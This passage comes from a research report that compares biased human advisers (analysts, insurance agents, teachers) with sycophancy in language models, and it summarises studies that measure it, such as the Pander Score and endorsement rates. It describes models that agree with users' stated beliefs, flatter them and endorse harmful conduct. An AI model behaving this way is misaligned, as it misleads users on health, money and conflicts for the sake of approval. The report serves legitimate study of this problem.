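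The audience also seems to matter. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, studied recommendations on 6,337 companies from 1994 to 2000. They compared each recommendation with the average view of the analysts covering the stock. Analysts were more favourable when their bank had an underwriting relationship with the company or a large brokerage business. They were less favourable, and their earnings forecasts were more accurate, when institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned more of the stock. Those institutions can punish bad advice through their votes in analyst polls and their commissions. However, institutions choose which stocks they own, and they may prefer companies that are easier to analyse.

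### What brokerages promote

The third design measures career concerns, the incentive created by hoping for a promotion or a better job. It examines which analysts get ahead before turning to their advice. Hong and Kubik lacked the kind of pay records Groysberg and colleagues had, but they followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000 and recorded who moved between firms. They classified the top ten brokerages in each year's *Institutional Investor* ranking as high-status and the rest as low-status.

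Hong and Kubik gave each analyst two scores, both averaged over three years. For accuracy, they ranked the analysts covering each stock by the size of their errors and converted the rank to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

The second most accurate of five analysts scores 75 for accuracy. Ranking analysts within each stock prevents them from scoring well merely by covering predictable companies. The optimism score is the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the other analysts' average for the same stock.

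The analysis has to include both the optimism and accuracy scores. The consensus was usually too high, so analysts who went above it tended to be less accurate, and a penalty for inaccuracy could hide any reward for optimism. Hong and Kubik therefore compared analysts with similar accuracy, and also controlled for experience, employer, year, and the number and type of stocks covered.

In an average year, 2.73% of the experienced analysts at low-status firms moved up to a high-status one. Being in the most optimistic tenth raised that chance by about 2.5 percentage points, or 90%, so that roughly five analysts in a hundred moved up instead of three. At high-status firms, the most optimistic analysts were also more than a third less likely to move down. There was no clear penalty for being in the most pessimistic tenth.

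Brokerages rewarded accuracy too. The least accurate tenth of analysts had about half the usual chance of moving up and were 62% more likely to move down. The most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to move up. For analysts who covered more stocks that their own firm had underwritten, inaccuracy hurt their careers less and optimism protected them more, although the statistical evidence is weaker. Inaccuracy also mattered less during the boom. Being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points up to 1995 and by 4.6 points after that.

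These results show what the job market favoured, but not whether any analyst raised a forecast to win a promotion. Optimism may be correlated with something the data don't record, such as a talent for persuading clients. Hong and Kubik note that an optimistic report needs supporting models and projections, which take skill to produce.

A firm can also make its advice more optimistic by changing who gives it. Hong and Kubik recount how Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget. They say Cohen's valuation models could not support the figures that internet companies' managers were giving out, whereas Blodget accepted them. If Blodget believed those figures, Merrill's research became more bullish without anyone writing something they thought was false. Reinforcement learning can likewise produce sycophancy without any intention to please.

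### Four explanations of the same optimism

A favourable recommendation from an affiliated analyst has at least four possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | Why the recommendation is favourable | Earnings forecast for the same stock | Later returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | The analyst recommends more than they believe, in order to gain something | Less optimistic than the recommendation | Poor |
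| Sincere optimism | The analyst believes the stock is good and is wrong | Optimistic too | Poor |
| Selection | The issuer chose a bank whose analysts already liked it | Optimistic too | Poor, because the keenest of several honest opinions tends to be too high |
| Better information | The analyst knows something good about the company | Optimistic and accurate | Good |

The returns Michaely and Womack measured rule out better information as the main explanation in their sample, but the other three explanations all predict poor returns. So Michaely and Womack sent their findings to 31 finance professionals and asked whether conflict of interest or selection explained them better. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. Those bankers' answers carry some weight because they went against the bankers' own interest, but the survey measures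 opinions about other people's motives.

O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) looked for a behaviour that selection would not explain. As Carapeto and Gietzmann (2006) explain in *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations*, an issuer might well choose a bank whose analysts think highly of it, but it has no obvious reason to choose one whose analysts are slow to downgrade, unless it wants bad news to reach investors late. O'Brien and colleagues found that affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade than unaffiliated analysts covering the same issuer.

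Carapeto and Gietzmann repeated the test in Britain, where every listed company must keep a broker to advise it on what it tells the market. Most of these brokers belong to investment banks, so the tie is permanent and does not begin with a share offering. The affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade and faster to upgrade, and the gap narrowed after the 2003 settlement between US regulators and the large banks.

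However, slow downgrades don't prove distortion, because selection can also cause them by giving the affiliated analyst a higher starting estimate. Suppose analysts recommend buying any stock they expect to return at least 10%. The analyst at the issuer's bank honestly expects 20%, and an outside analyst expects 12%. Bad news then lowers both estimates by 5 points, to 15% and 7%. The outsider downgrades, while the bank's analyst still sincerely recommends buying. The delay itself is also in some doubt, since Ljungqvist and colleagues found little evidence that strong client ties delayed downgrades after bad news.

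Ljungqvist and colleagues also cite evidence against selection. Favourable recommendations did not raise a bank's chance of managing the company's next offering, which suggests that issuers were not choosing banks on that basis. This is also a problem for the strategic explanation, because slanting a report apparently does not help an analyst win a deal. Analysts could still slant reports because they fear losing an existing client, or because bankers who believe that flattery works put pressure on them.

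### One analyst, one stock, one day

Malmendier and Shanthikumar used a more direct test, comparing an analyst's published recommendation for a company with the same analyst's earnings forecast for it. An analyst who sincerely thinks the company will do well should be optimistic in both, while one who is distorting on purpose has more to gain from distorting the recommendation.

Affiliated analysts have reason to inflate their recommendations but not their earnings forecasts, because investors and company managers respond differently to each. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, using trade size as a rough guide to whether the investor was large or small. Large investors discounted affiliated analysts' recommendations, but small investors took them at face value. When analysts revised their earnings forecasts, large investors bought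 or sold in the direction of the change, whereas small investors bought whether the news was good or bad. Inflating a recommendation therefore attracts small investors and does the analyst little harm, while inflating a forecast mostly damages the analyst's reputation with large investors. Company managers also like a buy rating, but they prefer an earnings forecast they can beat.

In the full sample, 63% of affiliated analysts' recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 54% for unaffiliated analysts. The affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were no higher, and if anything slightly lower. This could still reflect differences between the people or the companies, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar narrowed the sample. They kept only analysts who were affiliated with some of their companies and not with others, and only companies that had recently sold shares. Each forecast also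 had to come from the same analyst, on the same stock and the same day, as a recommendation. They then estimated

forecast optimism = a + b × recommendation optimism + c × affiliated + d × (affiliated × recommendation optimism) + controls

Optimism here means how far a recommendation or forecast is above the consensus. The slope shows whether more optimistic recommendations come with higher forecasts, and it is b for unaffiliated analysts and b + d for affiliated ones. If analysts' optimism is sincere, both slopes should be positive.

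The estimate of b was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of d was about −0.63, large enough to make the slope for affiliated analysts negative. When affiliated analysts were more optimistic than their peers in a recommendation, they tended to be more pessimistic in the forecast they issued that day.

Selection does not easily explain this. If the issuer had picked the bank because its analyst honestly expected more of the company, the analyst's forecasts should have been higher too. Differences in skill or temperament are also unlikely explanations, because the sample contains only analysts who worked on both sides of the comparison. Affiliated analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were lower as well, so they probably weren't combining low forecasts with buy ratings because they expected a poor year followed by fast growth.

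The study is well designed, but its statistical evidence is fairly weak. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested only whether d was below zero. On the more common two-sided test, which checks for a difference from zero in either direction, their basic estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. A recommendation also depends on the share price, so an analyst who expects disappointing earnings can still honestly recommend a stock they think is underpriced.

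Malmendier and Shanthikumar then built a score for individual analysts, the "two-tongues metric", by subtracting forecast optimism from recommendation optimism after putting both on a similar scale. The score was above zero in 56% of cases, and they concluded that more than half of all analysts distort strategically. That conclusion is too strong, because about half the scores would be above zero even if the two measures differed only by random noise, and the median score was just 0.02.

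The persistence of the score is better evidence. Analysts who scored above zero on a stock did so again the next time in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for those who had not. These figures were almost the same for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, so a list of banking ties would miss many analysts who repeatedly paired an optimistic recommendation with a less optimistic forecast. An analyst's score on one stock was a weaker predictor of the score on another, with 55% against 51%. This suggests that the cause is mostly the analyst's situation with a particular company, and less the analyst's character.

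### When a low forecast is the favour

Managers want a forecast they can beat, so the analyst's low forecast may be meant to please them, just like the favourable recommendation. If so, the analyst's real opinion may differ from both.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, studied forecasts biased in ways that help executives. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after an earnings announcement. They benefit if analysts start the new year with high forecasts, which support the share price while executives sell, and end it with low ones, which the company can beat. For a company that goes on to earn $2.00 per share, an obliging analyst might forecast $2.10 early in the year and $1.98 just before the announcement. The two errors partly cancel, so they average only $0.04, and a study of only the final forecast would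 find the analyst accurate and slightly pessimistic.

Ke and Yu sorted analysts' forecasts from 1983 to mid-2000 by whether the first and last forecasts for a period were above or below actual earnings. Their data end shortly before a US rule stopped companies from giving private information to favoured analysts. Analysts whose first forecast was too high and whose last was too low made the most accurate final forecasts, scoring about 6.5 points higher than the others on a relative scale from 0 to 100 like Hong and Kubik's. They were also less likely to lose their jobs, even when Ke and Yu held accuracy constant.

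The effect on jobs was modest. About 15% of analysts lost their jobs in a given year by Ke and Yu's loose definition, which counts anyone who disappeared from the forecasting database, including people who left for something better. An increase of one standard deviation in the high-then-low pattern lowered the chance of job loss by 1 percentage point, while an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy lowered it by almost 4.

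Ke and Yu interpret this as an exchange in which analysts biased their forecasts to please managers, and managers told them more in return, which improved their final forecasts. But an analyst who innocently starts out too optimistic, works hard and revises downward would produce the same pattern and also end up accurate. Two further findings favour the first explanation. The pattern was associated with a larger gain in accuracy, and a larger drop in the risk of losing a job, for analysts covering companies whose executives were selling heavily. And for annual forecasts, analysts who showed the pattern in one year were more accurate the next, even compared with others who had been equally accurate to begin with.

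If Ke and Yu are right, analysts can get better information by strategically distorting their forecasts, so an accurate record doesn't prove that an analyst is independent. The results also held at brokerages with no investment banking business, so the pressure to distort doesn't depend on banking deals.

Ke and Yu contradict Hong and Kubik on one point, finding in their regressions that analysts who forecast above the consensus were more likely to lose their jobs. The two studies used the same forecasting database for nearly the same years, but Hong and Kubik counted moves between firms of different status, while most of the analysts Ke and Yu counted as losing their jobs had dropped out of the database. Optimism may have helped analysts who stayed in the profession without protecting those at risk of leaving it. Until someone reconciles the two results, the 90% figure is better read as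 evidence about who reached the top firms than as evidence that optimism helped analysts' careers in general.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

Personal financial advisers' own investments show what they believe, which gives researchers a test that the analyst studies lack. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared the accounts of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers invested their own money the same way they steered clients to invest, trading frequently, buying funds that had recently done well, and choosing expensive actively managed funds over cheap index funds.

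Most of these advisers apparently believed what they told clients. If they had known the advice was poor, they would have had little reason to follow it themselves, except perhaps to convince clients. They kept similar portfolios even after leaving the industry, when they had no clients to convince.

This finding is compatible with Malmendier and Shanthikumar's because the two studies cover different jobs. An analyst publishes several outputs for different audiences and can bias one without changing the others, while an adviser who sells funds to households gives one kind of advice to one kind of client. Incentives can still be responsible for biased advice when the advisers are sincere. A firm that depends on fund commissions has a strong reason to hire people who believe in expensive funds, and to train recruits to believe in them, much as a brokerage might promote sincere optimists.

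The right remedy depends on whether advisers believe their own advice. Analysts who skew their recommendations to please a client already have a better estimate, and could publish it if the pressure went away. Advisers who believe their own bad advice have no better estimate to offer, so without commissions they would keep recommending the same funds until someone taught them otherwise or replaced them.

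## Choosing the human cases that resemble training on user ratings

An affiliated stock analyst usually pleases an issuer or an employer and misleads investors, whereas a chatbot trained on its users' ratings pleases and misleads the same person. The difference matters because misled investors can punish the analyst by withholding poll votes and commissions. A chatbot user who has just read a flattering answer has no reason to complain, at least until the plan it praised fails or the quarrel it encouraged gets worse.

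The human cases closest to training on user ratings are those in which the person who gets the advice also rates it or pays for it. Researchers have carefully studied financial advisers whose clients can take their money elsewhere, insurance agents whose customers can decline to buy, and teachers whose students rate them.

### Clients who bring a portfolio

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained people to pose as clients with different existing portfolios and sent them to financial advisers. Some portfolios showed a bias that benefits advisers financially, such as chasing returns by buying whatever has recently gone up. Others held company stock or index funds with very low fees, which went against the advisers' interests.

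Because the researchers assigned the portfolios, they could see how advisers treated each kind of client. The advisers encouraged returns-chasing, which an adviser who only wanted to help would have discouraged. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. An adviser who only wanted to please would have approved of whatever the client already owned, and one who only wanted to help would have left that portfolio alone.

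These advisers mostly agreed with clients when agreeing earned them money. A wish to please can't explain why they told the clients with index funds to change their investments. The study is therefore better evidence about a chatbot whose developer earns money from its recommendations, for instance through referral fees, than about one trained only on ratings. It still suggests that clients can't count on a paid adviser to correct their mistakes.

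### Customers who say what they have heard

To tell whether an adviser is trying to please the client or make a sale, a study has to vary the client's opinion independently of the client's needs. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) did this with life insurance agents in India, who earned commission by selling one insurer's policies.

A term policy pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. A whole-life policy costs far more because it also includes savings, which are a bad deal. In one comparison, a 35-year-old man could pay 25,186 rupees a year (about $500) for 16 years for a savings policy from India's largest insurer. He could instead buy a term policy with the same basic cover for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates. After 25 years, the certificates alone would be worth 50%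 more than the savings policy. But agents earn more from selling whole-life policies, which pay a higher rate of commission on a much larger premium.

Whole-life insurance may still suit someone who can't save without being forced to, so the researchers gave their trained customers different needs. Some customers, chosen at random, said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, a need that a term policy suits. The others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline. The researchers separately randomised which of the two products each customer said they had heard might be good for them, and for some it was the wrong one for their needs. The customers memorised their scripts and did not know what the researchers were testing.

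Customers who needed term insurance were 12 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation that included it. Those who said they had heard it was good were 10 points more likely, so mentioning this affected the advice almost as much as needing the insurance did.

Agents went along with the customer's belief even when correcting it would have earned them more. If a customer favoured term insurance but needed help with saving, an agent could honestly have recommended the product with the higher commission. Anagol and colleagues infer that contradicting customers puts the sale at risk. This makes the experiment better evidence than the audit study is that agents lean toward the client's opinion.

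An agent might reasonably have treated the customer's remark as a clue to what they needed. Anagol and colleagues reply that such an agent would give the remark less weight when the customer had also stated a conflicting need, and they found no sign that agents did so. The reply is sensible, but the experiment could have missed a small difference.

The agents gave up very little to please these customers, mostly adding a term policy to a whole-life one. They recommended only whole-life to 74% of the customers best served by term insurance, and only term to 5%. Having heard good things about term insurance raised a customer's chance of a term-only recommendation by just 2 percentage points. Neither customers' beliefs nor their needs noticeably changed the premium that agents proposed. In the 2017 published version, Anagol and colleagues add that agents appear to focus on maximising premiums,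 and therefore their own commissions.

In terms of the earlier weighted-average example, these agents combined a large fixed slant toward whole-life insurance with a smaller response to the customer's view. The fixed slant came at least partly from commissions, which a model trained only on ratings does not earn. The relevant figure for judging approval-based training is therefore the 10-point response, not the 74%. Even the 10 points may be a poor estimate of how far a model would lean toward a user's view, because an agent who gave in completely to a customer who favoured term insurance would have lost most of the commission.

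### Students who rate their teachers

Students' ratings of their teachers resemble chatbot ratings more closely than purchases do, because giving a rating is free. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared such ratings with students' later achievement at the US Air Force Academy.

The academy assigns students to teachers at random in its required courses, so good students can't seek out good teachers. Everyone teaching introductory calculus uses the same syllabus and exam. One teacher grades each exam question for all students, so lenient marking can't do much for a teacher's own class. Students have to take later courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautics, however badly they did in calculus. The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

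Carrell and West ranked calculus teachers by their average student rating and by their estimated effects on students' results in calculus and in the later courses. Teachers whose students did well in calculus tended to get better ratings (rank correlation 0.36), but those whose students did well later tended to get worse ones (−0.31). The teacher who ranked last for later results was sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

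The students' ratings partly tracked their performance on a real exam, so they were not rewarding charm alone. But they could not see how well the course had prepared them for the next course. The pattern was the same for all six rating questions, including one about how much the student had learned.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every teacher sees the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may stick closely to it while the more experienced ones teach a broader course. Students of associate and full professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers but better afterward, which fits this explanation.

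The negative correlation of −0.31 is modest. It accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rank, and the results for three of the six questions are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect on each student was also small, since a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised later results by 5% of a standard deviation. In an earlier version covering all subjects, Carrell and West claimed only that ratings predict later results poorly, not that higher ratings go with worse results.

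However, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari also found a negative relationship in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, which studied Bocconi University, where students were again assigned to teachers at random. They suggest that students rate a teacher by how much they enjoyed the experience. As evidence, they found that the ratings also responded to the weather.

Neither study is about sycophancy in the strict sense, because the students had stated no opinion for a teacher to endorse. The correlations show what a reward based on these ratings would favour, much as the reward tilt does for a model, but they don't show that any teacher changed their methods to get better ratings. This evidence is most useful for tutoring chatbots, whose users may prefer a finished solution to a hint that would have taught them more.

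### Who judges, and what they can check

The table sets the three human cases beside a chatbot whose users rate its answers.

| | Financial adviser | Insurance agent | Teacher | Chatbot rated by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person advised can give | Their business | A purchase | A rating | A rating |
| What the adviser can see of their wishes | The existing portfolio | A stated belief and a stated need | Reactions in class and past ratings | The prompt and the conversation so far |
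| What the person can't easily check | Whether the advice will pay off | Whether another product is better value | Whether the course prepares them for the next one | Often, whether the answer is right |
| What else pulls on the advice | Fees | Commission | Professional standards, the shared syllabus and exam | Other rewards used in training |

All three human cases are better guides to AI sycophancy when the model's users rate it. Contractors who rate answers to other people's questions have no stake in the user's plan, so they are more like Prendergast's supervisor.

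Even when the raters are users, rating an answer differs from buying a product. The insurance customer is about to commit money for years and so has a reason to think hard about the advice, while a chatbot user can approve an answer with one click and lose nothing if it was bad. In this respect, the insurance experiment may understate the danger of sycophancy from training on user ratings.

Another difference is that an insurance agent wins or loses each customer separately, while a reward model pools the judgments of many people. Pooling cancels out some individual tastes, but it doesn't necessarily cancel out a preference for agreement. Suppose one user believes term insurance is best, another believes whole-life is, and each gives a higher rating to the answer that agrees. The two users want opposite advice, but a reward model that scores each answer together with its prompt can learn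 that answers matching the belief in the prompt get higher ratings. The human evidence therefore remains a good guide despite this difference, as long as many users share the preference for agreement.

Customers who seem able to check the advice get somewhat better advice. In another of their experiments, Anagol and colleagues had some customers say they had shopped around and knew the main types of policy, while others said they did not understand life insurance very well. Both groups described the same needs, which called for a term policy. The knowledgeable customers were 10 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation that included term insurance, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. They were not detectably more likely to get a recommendation for term insurance alone.

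Whether chatbot users can check an answer depends on the question as well as the user. A programmer can run the suggested code before rating it, so we can infer little about that rating from insurance customers. But the same programmer may have no way to check advice about a lawsuit or a marriage. The human cases are most useful as evidence for questions like these, where the outcome comes late or never becomes clear.

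The calculus exam in the teaching evidence was a real check, marked fairly and soon after the course. Even so, teachers whose students did better on the exam tended to see those students do worse in later courses, at least in the estimates that Carrell and West used to rank the teachers. Similarly, a user who has confirmed that an answer works today may still be a poor judge of whether it helped.

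### What the adviser can see, and how long the record lasts

An adviser can lean toward a client's opinion only after learning what it is. The insurance customers in the experiment revealed theirs in a sentence or two, much like a user who asks a factual question and adds a tentative guess at the answer, so the experiment is an unusually close match on this point. Its design would also work for a chatbot. A tester could vary the facts in a prompt and the user's stated belief separately, then compare how much each changes the answer.

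The resemblance is weaker in longer exchanges. The agents talked with each customer for about 35 minutes on average and could watch the customer's face. A chatbot usually has only the text, but a long conversation may contain far more about the user's hopes than an insurance customer would tell a stranger. Studies of catering are a weak guide when the user gives no hint of an opinion, because the model has nothing to agree with, though it may still flatter the user or answer with too much confidence.

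Reputation can restrain an adviser who expects people to remember bad advice, and it may have restrained analysts in their quarterly forecasts. The insurance agents, who tried to close the sale on the first visit, are the closer match to training that scores each answer soon after the model gives it, with no later correction when the advice turns out badly. Evidence from the analysts' forecasts therefore probably makes approval-based training look safer than it is.

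A chatbot's developer has a lasting reputation, and users can leave. But a reputation restrains bad advice only if it depends on how the advice turned out. Carrell and West averaged each teacher's ratings over a whole career, and those averages were negatively correlated with students' later results. More ratings reduce the effect of chance but can't add information that no rater had. The developer's reputation weakens the analogy with insurance agents only if complaints about bad outcomes reach the people who design the training.

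### Does the bias need a motive?

The strongest argument against using human evidence is that people respond to incentives by anticipating them. An insurance agent hears what the customer believes, expects to lose the sale by contradicting it, and chooses what to say. Training can make a model agree more often without any of these steps, simply because answers that agreed with the user scored well.

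The word "sycophancy" obscures this difference. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word to ancient Athens, where it referred to people who made false accusations for personal gain. They argue that it implies a human motive, and recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't measure how people perceive the model's behaviour. The definition of sycophancy used in this report does not require a motive.

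Human institutions can also produce biased advice without anyone intending it. Suppose that 20 of a firm's 100 insurance agents tend to agree with customers and the other 80 tend to correct them. The agreeing agents sell more, so 90% of them stay each year, compared with 70% of the others. If the firm hires nobody new, about 12 agreeing agents and 13 correcting ones remain after five years. The share who agree has risen from 20% to 47%, although no agent has changed their advice.

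This calculation uses the training formula, with the chance of staying for five years replacing the reward-based weight. The change is the same as training would produce with a reward gap of 1 and a β of about 1.26.

Markets may well select advisers in this way. Schoar, who worked on the audit study, has argued that poorly informed customers can make it hard for honest advisers to compete with those who exaggerate. Some of the agents Anagol and colleagues studied may also have sincerely believed in whole-life insurance, as the Canadian financial advisers apparently believed in their expensive funds. India's official study guide for new agents describes whole-life insurance as a product that nothing else can replicate.

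But promotion doesn't always favour the advisers whom clients like best. At the Air Force Academy, senior professors' students did better later but tended to give lower ratings. The academy may have promoted people for reasons other than ratings, or teachers may have improved with experience.

Sincere belief also explains only part of the insurance results. An agent who thinks whole-life insurance is best will recommend it to everyone, which accounts for a consistent bias toward it but not for agents changing their advice when the customer mentioned a different product. They may have done so deliberately, to save the sale. Or they may have lost sales by contradicting customers and picked up a habit of going along with them, without ever thinking it through. That habit would be the nearest human equivalent of what training does to a model, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a deliberate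 attempt to please the customer.

The lack of a motive therefore does little to weaken human evidence about which way a reward will push advice, since choice, selection and habit can all push it the same way. Predictions about how fast and how far the advice will move are weakened more, because a firm selects among people over several years, while a training run can adjust one tendency in a model across thousands of prompts without replacing anything else.

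Human evidence is least reliable for remedies that depend on an adviser's motives. An adviser who slants advice deliberately may stop when the bonus for doing so is taken away. Removing the reward from a trained model prevents further reinforcement, but the model keeps its existing tendency until more training changes it.

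## Measuring sycophancy in language models and tracing it to training

Evidence from human advisers can suggest which way a reward will push a model, but an auditor has to test the model to measure how far it has moved. Most study designs for human advisers have a counterpart for models. Some work better on models because a tester can repeat a question thousands of times and change only what the user seems to believe.

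### Two users with different beliefs

In the Indian insurance experiment, customers with the same needs told agents they had heard good things about different products. A similar test for a model uses a pair of prompts that differ in one sentence. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants available in 2023 to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. They then repeated each request with an added remark that the user really liked or really disliked the text. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user said they liked it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

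Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated this test with GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. When the user claimed to like the text, the model's comments were more positive than they were without that remark in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. When the user claimed to dislike the text, the figure was 2.2%. If the remarks made no difference, both figures would be near 50%. The test counts a slightly more positive comment the same as a much more positive one, so it doesn't measure how large the change was.

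Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure the size of the shift. Their method has four steps.

1. They wrote 349 propositions on topics such as history, nutrition, politics and the paranormal. One states that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores by more than a given amount.
2. Two language models wrote about 32 realistic prompts for each proposition. Some came from a user who seemed to believe it, some from a user who doubted it, and some from a neutral user.
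3. The same two models also acted as judges. They estimated how likely the user seemed to think the proposition was, and how likely the response made it sound. To put a number on a vague answer, the judges imagined a sincere speaker and asked what that speaker would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition were true. A price of 30 cents means 30%.
4. The researchers dropped any prompt in which either judge found substantial new evidence, because a model should respond to evidence. They also dropped cases where the judges' estimates differed by more than 0.2.

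For each model and proposition, they then fitted a line:

log-odds of the response's belief = a + b × log-odds of the user's belief + error

The Pander Score is the average slope b, multiplied by 100. It corresponds to the weight w in the earlier weighted-average example, with both beliefs expressed in log-odds. On that scale, a move from 95% to 99% is about eight times as large as a move from 50% to 55%.

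Suppose a model would tell a neutral user that a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If the model's score is 28, its answer would suggest about 40% to a user who puts the chance at 20%, and about 60% to a user who puts it at 80%. If its score is 70, the two answers would suggest 27% and 73%.

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives the results for the eight developers' flagship models as of August 2026.

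| Model | Developer | Score in conversation | Score on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | +28 | +70 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | +18 | +45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | +7 | +18 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | +7 | +24 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | +1 | +19 |

In the conversational prompts, the user mostly wants an answer to a question, while in the instructional ones the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. Going along with a premise is often harmless, as when someone wants talking points for a debate. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only the instructions where two additional judges were each at least 90% certain that the truth mattered, for example because someone's health depended on it.

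All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation. When one user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 reproduced the number, while Claude Fable 5 used a figure that the research supports. Fable 5's average still rose from +1 in conversation to +19 on instructions, so an auditor who only asks questions could miss most of the sycophancy in a model that people use mainly for tasks.

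The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. It barely changed when the researchers resampled the propositions, and replacing the judges with a model from a third company reversed no statistically significant difference. But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts written by one of the two prompt-writing models than on the other's. Fable 5's +1 is therefore probably an average of a positive score on one set and a negative score on the other.

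Its average also hides differences between topics. Fable 5 scored +17 on moral claims and −8 on contested social science, where its answers leaned against the user. These errors partly cancel in the average, as an adviser's can across clients with opposite beliefs. An auditor should check the scores by topic before concluding that a model isn't sycophantic.

The prompts also differ in more than the user's belief. A believer may ask how to persuade friends, while a sceptic asks for the evidence, and an honest writer might sound more certain in one answer than in the other. Changing only one sentence of a prompt avoids this problem but makes the prompts less natural, so a careful audit would use both methods.

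### Praise that everyone receives

A model can have a Pander Score of zero and still flatter every user. Suppose the evidence suggests that a business plan has a 30% chance of success, but the model tells both a hopeful founder and a doubtful one that the chance is 85%. The slope is zero because both founders get the same answer. The constant a absorbs the exaggeration, much as the stock effect in the regression on affiliation absorbs optimism shared by all analysts.

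Testers need an outside standard to detect this kind of flattery. They can check a forecast against the outcome, but advice about a user's conduct has no such outcome, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues used human judgments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They measured how often each of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

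On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On statements describing deception, illegal acts and other harmful conduct, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

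The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points. The relative increase on general advice would be much larger, since 87% is more than twice 39%.

These rates count only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. On general advice, the typical model did so for about 885 of 3,027 prompts, so the 87% is a share of those responses, not of all users. The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% by design, because the researchers chose posts whose authors had lost the vote. A second group of fair-minded people would have sided with some of those posters. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion holds when they use the judgments of paid crowdworkers as the standard instead. The models they tested are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but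 the method still works.

Another test doesn't require human judgments as a standard for each model. The tester describes the same conflict from each side in separate conversations and checks whether the model clears both people of blame. When Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 pairs of stories, GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides in 25% of pairs, and in 63% when instructed to put agreement first. Sometimes neither person is to blame, so the right figure isn't necessarily zero, but a high rate is still a warning sign. The test also catches a model that sides with whoever is talking, even if its answers never shift toward a stated opinion.

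### What people reward

Hong and Kubik studied which analysts brokerages promoted. The equivalent question for a model is which answers people approve of, and Sharma and colleagues looked for the answer in data that Anthropic had used for training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers for which a rater had already chosen the better one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

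log-odds that raters prefer answer A = sum of (weight × feature difference)

where each difference is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The fitted weights correctly predicted 71% of choices that the researchers had set aside. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also helped an answer win.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify a small advantage. If agreement raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the reward gap is about 0.24. By the formula given earlier, a model that starts out endorsing a false belief 20% of the time would then reach 24% with a β of 1 and about 45% with a β of 5.

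These raters were judging answers to other people's questions. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a helpful one that corrected the mistake. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but did so less often for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and didn't share the user's stake in being right, so their errors probably reflect how hard it was to tell which answer was true.

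Cheng and colleagues tested people who did have a stake, or who imagined having one. In two experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, described earlier, 800 people discussed real conflicts of their own. Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those who received them were also more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the experiments with imagined conflicts.

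The study compared the supportive reply with one that took the other side, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the supportive reply either way.

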